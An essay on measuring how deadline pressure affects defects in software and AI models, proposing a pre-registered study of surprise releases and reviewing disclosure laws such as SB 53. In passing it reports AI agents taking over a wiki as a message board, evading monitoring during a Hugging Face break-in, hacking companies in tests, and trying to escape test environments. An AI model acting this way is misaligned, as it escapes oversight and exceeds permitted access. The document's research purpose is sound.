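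Edbert and colleagues measured pressure by how close a release date was. By this measure, a busy week can look like a careless one, and constant pressure doesn't show up. The open-source project Jenkins, for example, releases a version every Tuesday, so its developers are never more than a week from a deadline.

### Which projects get tight deadlines?

Managers don't assign deadlines at random. Suppose hard projects have 200 defects and easy ones have 100, whatever the deadline. If 60 percent of pressured projects are hard but only 20 percent of the others are, the pressured projects will average 160 defects and the others 120. Pressure will seem to increase defects by a third although it has no effect.

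Late requirement changes can have the same result, because they take up time and force developers to write unplanned code. But selection can also hide harm. Companies may expedite easy jobs, as the company Hale and colleagues studied might have done, or give important and urgent projects to their best engineers. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, people under high time pressure were less willing to continue a troubled project. If companies behave the same way, they will cancel some of their worst rushed projects before any defects reach users, and the remaining projects will make pressure look less harmful.

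Defects can also cause deadline pressure, because software with too many of them gets stuck in testing while the deadline approaches, as Ebert and Jones point out. This exaggerates the harm in any study that measures pressure during or after the project, but not in one that compares the estimate with the deadline at the start. The exaggeration could be part of the reason Cataldo, who measured workload during projects, found a clear rise in defects while the studies that compared estimates with deadlines did not, though unreliable estimates could also explain the difference.

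Kuutila and colleagues recommend statistical controls for other influences on quality. Controlling for a project's size makes sense, but controlling for the hours spent on testing would remove part of the effect of pressure, because pressure lowers quality partly by reducing those hours.

### Fewer reported defects, more escaped ones

Even with a perfect measure of pressure, researchers can count only the defects that somebody has found. For example, if a careful project has 100 defects and catches 80, while a rushed one has 120 and catches 60, the rushed project will appear to have fewer defects even though it has more.

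| | Careful project | Rushed project |
|---|---|---|
| Defects made | 100 | 120 |
| Found in testing | 80 | 60 |
| Escaped to users | 20 | 60 |
| Found by users in the first three months, if they find a quarter | 5 | 15 |
| Total on record after three months | 85 | 75 |

The rushed project looks 25 percent better in testing but lets three times as many defects escape. Adding three months of customer reports doesn't correct the impression. If x is the share of escaped defects that users have found, the totals are equal when:

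80 + 20x = 60 + 60x, or x = 0.5

The rushed project has the better defect record until users have found half of the defects that escaped testing. A study that counts only defects found in testing, as Nan, Harter and Thomas's did, will therefore tend to understate the harm from deadline pressure.

Two teams that test the same product separately can estimate how many defects it has in total:

total defects ≈ found by first team × found by second team / found by both

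If one team finds 60 defects in the rushed project, another finds 40, and 20 of these are the same, the estimated total is 120. Both teams tend to find the same easy defects, so the estimate is usually too low.

Most studies also count a spelling mistake and a loss of customers' data as one defect each, which could bias the results in either direction. The count exaggerates the harm if a rushed team repairs its worst defects first and releases only trivial ones, but understates it if the team never gets to the difficult parts of the program, where the worst defects are.

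The experiments avoid most of these problems but usually test students. Kuutila and colleagues cite a study in which time pressure improved the performance of professional accountants but worsened that of students, so experiments with students may exaggerate the harm to skilled work. The experiments also don't measure the harm caused when companies skip work. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* used online players to represent whole companies, which makes its results even harder to generalize.

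### Counting faults in AI models

There is no agreed way to count an AI model's faults. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks companies' claims about such risks are too imprecise to verify or disprove.

Experts can also disagree after seeing the same evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used a private version of the report and other unpublished data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. If researchers counted crossed thresholds as faults, the total would depend on whose judgement they used.

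Incidents are easier to count, but the number on record depends on much more than how safe the models are:

known incidents = tasks × incidents per task × share noticed × share disclosed

Suppose that in one year people give AI models ten times as many tasks, the rate of incidents per task halves, and companies get twice as good at noticing them. Known incidents will rise tenfold even though each task is safer. More capable models can also cause incidents by succeeding where weaker models would have failed. If a weak model tries to break out of its test environment and fails, probably nobody outside the company hears about it. Because competition has increased over the same years, a simple count of incidents would exaggerate the harm from racing.

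Companies that disclose incidents late can look safer than they are. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before the public did. Companies can also miss incidents. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what its agents were doing during the Hugging Face break-in. A hurried company may have weaker monitoring and more reason to keep quiet, so its record could look better than a careful rival's.

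Better tests create another false trend. Suppose an old model had 50 faults and testers found 30 percent of them, while a new model has 40 and better tests find 60 percent. Testers then know of 15 faults in the old model and 24 in the new one, so the new model appears to have 60 percent more faults when it has 20 percent fewer. Testers can correct for this by running the new tests on the old model, if the company still makes it available.

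Information about testing time is just as uneven, since most of it comes from leaks or from what companies and testers chose to say. Leaks are probably more often about short testing periods, because people complain about those, while companies have more reason to mention long ones.

### Released to whom?

A company's staff may use a model for months before the company decides to release it. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026 and that Anthropic announced it six weeks later, on 7 April. The general release of Mythos-class models came in June, about four months after the model became available internally. For harm that begins with internal use, only tests run before 24 February count as "before release".

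Delaney and colleagues think internal-only periods have become shorter since GPT-4, but their evidence is how long outsiders had GPT-5. They also acknowledge that the exact length of internal use is often unknown.

If researchers treat all of this time as testing, they will overestimate how carefully companies check their models before using them. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing", according to Gioino. Anthropic has said that when its Claude models hacked three companies during tests, the models were running without the monitoring used on public versions. The published evaluations may therefore describe a safer setup than the one staff use.

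The theory has a similar weakness. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's new abilities create profit and risk only after a delay between internal development and public release. That is reasonable for profit from customers, but risk can come before release, as the break-ins of 2026 did during internal tests. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding a model back from the public without also delaying development and internal use. A company that did this would look very cautious if judged only by its public release dates.

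Some models have several release dates or none. In September 2026 Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public and gave it only a limited release (AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) reports that employees of the two companies fear some internal models are too powerful ever to release. A study of released models would leave these out, missing some of the most dangerous models and some of the best examples of companies holding back.

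Even the dates of internal use are approximate. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* compares Anthropic's internal and public models between late February and late September 2026 and finds that the internal ones were ahead by an average of about five points on a capability index. It dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, but a small team may have had it earlier, so the real gap could be larger.

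Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, write that companies can keep training an internal model and connecting it to other systems without clear versions. There may then be no single date by which testing should have finished.

### A study of surprise releases

A study of AI comparable to Hill and Stein's work on proteins would need companies to record what they planned as well as what they did. It could then measure the effect of pressure using unexpected releases by rivals, which put pressure on a company regardless of how hard its own model is to test.

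Such a study might work as follows:

1. Before collecting data, the researchers publish their definition of a surprise. For example, it could be a major release in a week when forecasters had given it less than a 10 percent chance.
2. When a company has the final checkpoint of a model, it gives an outside organisation a sealed list of the tests it plans to run and its planned release date.
3. The company records when each test starts and finishes, which tests it drops and when it releases the model, both to staff and to the public.
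4. Six months after the public release, outside testers spend the same number of hours on every model, using the same tests, and count the faults they find by severity.

The researchers would then compare models that were in testing when a surprise happened with models that were not:

effect of a surprise = average change from planned window with a surprise − average change without one

If companies cut nine days from their planned windows after a surprise and two days otherwise, the effect is seven days. The same comparison works for the share of planned tests completed and the number of faults found later. Equal testing hours keep the number of users from distorting the fault count, and the sealed plan prevents a company from shortening its list of tests afterwards and reporting that it completed them all.

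Registering the analysis in advance matters because researchers have many choices in how they do it. Souza and colleagues got contradictory answers from three attempts at the same question about Firefox. AI researchers could try several definitions of a surprise and report the one that gave a striking result.

The main weakness is the small number of models. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 percent level, a study needs roughly this many models in each group:

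models per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / effect)²

If changes to the planned window typically vary by ten days, detecting a cut of ten days requires 16 models per group, or 32 in total. Five companies that each release four models a year would release that many in about a year and a half, if surprises affected half of the models. Detecting a cut of five days would require 128 models in total, which would take more than six years. Models from the same company also resemble each other, so more would be needed in practice.

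The study would probably understate the total effect of racing. Companies that always expect competition may already plan short testing windows, so a surprise would show only the effect of the extra pressure. A company might also respond to a better rival model by delaying its own to improve it, which could lengthen testing. The study should therefore also report the planned windows and record why each date moved.

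### What companies have to disclose

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, explains that a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it makes a new frontier model available to a third party. Internal use alone doesn't trigger this duty. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists what the report must contain, including the release date. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

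| Data the study needs | Must companies publish it under SB 53? |
|---|---|
| Public release date | Yes |
| Date of first internal use | No |
| Date of the final checkpoint | No |
| Start and end of each test | No |
| Tests planned and completed | No, only summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Outside testers' access | Only the extent of their involvement |
| Faults found later | No, but critical incidents go to the state |

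Large developers also have to send California summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Kwon and Casper say these summaries are confidential and don't include the underlying evaluation data, and they found no independent way to verify them.

California's incident data will also be of limited use to researchers. Developers must report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 2027 the state must publish a yearly summary of the reports, but ObjectSecurity, a security company, notes that the summary will be anonymised and aggregated. Researchers can't match an incident to a testing window if they don't know which model caused it.

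Delaney and colleagues point out that New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text, so it doesn't fill these gaps, though it does require incident reports within 72 hours. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that large developers must register by 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has passed a law that takes effect in 2027.

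European regulators may learn more than the public does. Companies that sign the European code of practice must tell the EU's AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop other models. DWT's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) notes that such disclosures go to regulators under EU rules, while California's report is public. Outside researchers could use the European information only if regulators or companies shared it.

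So no law or framework in force in 2026 appears to make companies publish when they froze a model, when they tested it or which planned tests they dropped. California may go further. Moses (2026) reports in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that an executive order in September asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification and on auditors who work inside the companies. On 18 November the state released its next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Auditors would help with this study only if they recorded dates and plans as well as conclusions.

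Companies could provide the data without a law. In early 2026, four of them gave METR access to their most capable internal models, which is much more sensitive than a list of dates. A rival could learn something from the date of a final checkpoint, but very little if the company published it six months after release. Drug companies already have to submit detailed trial plans to the FDA before testing begins.
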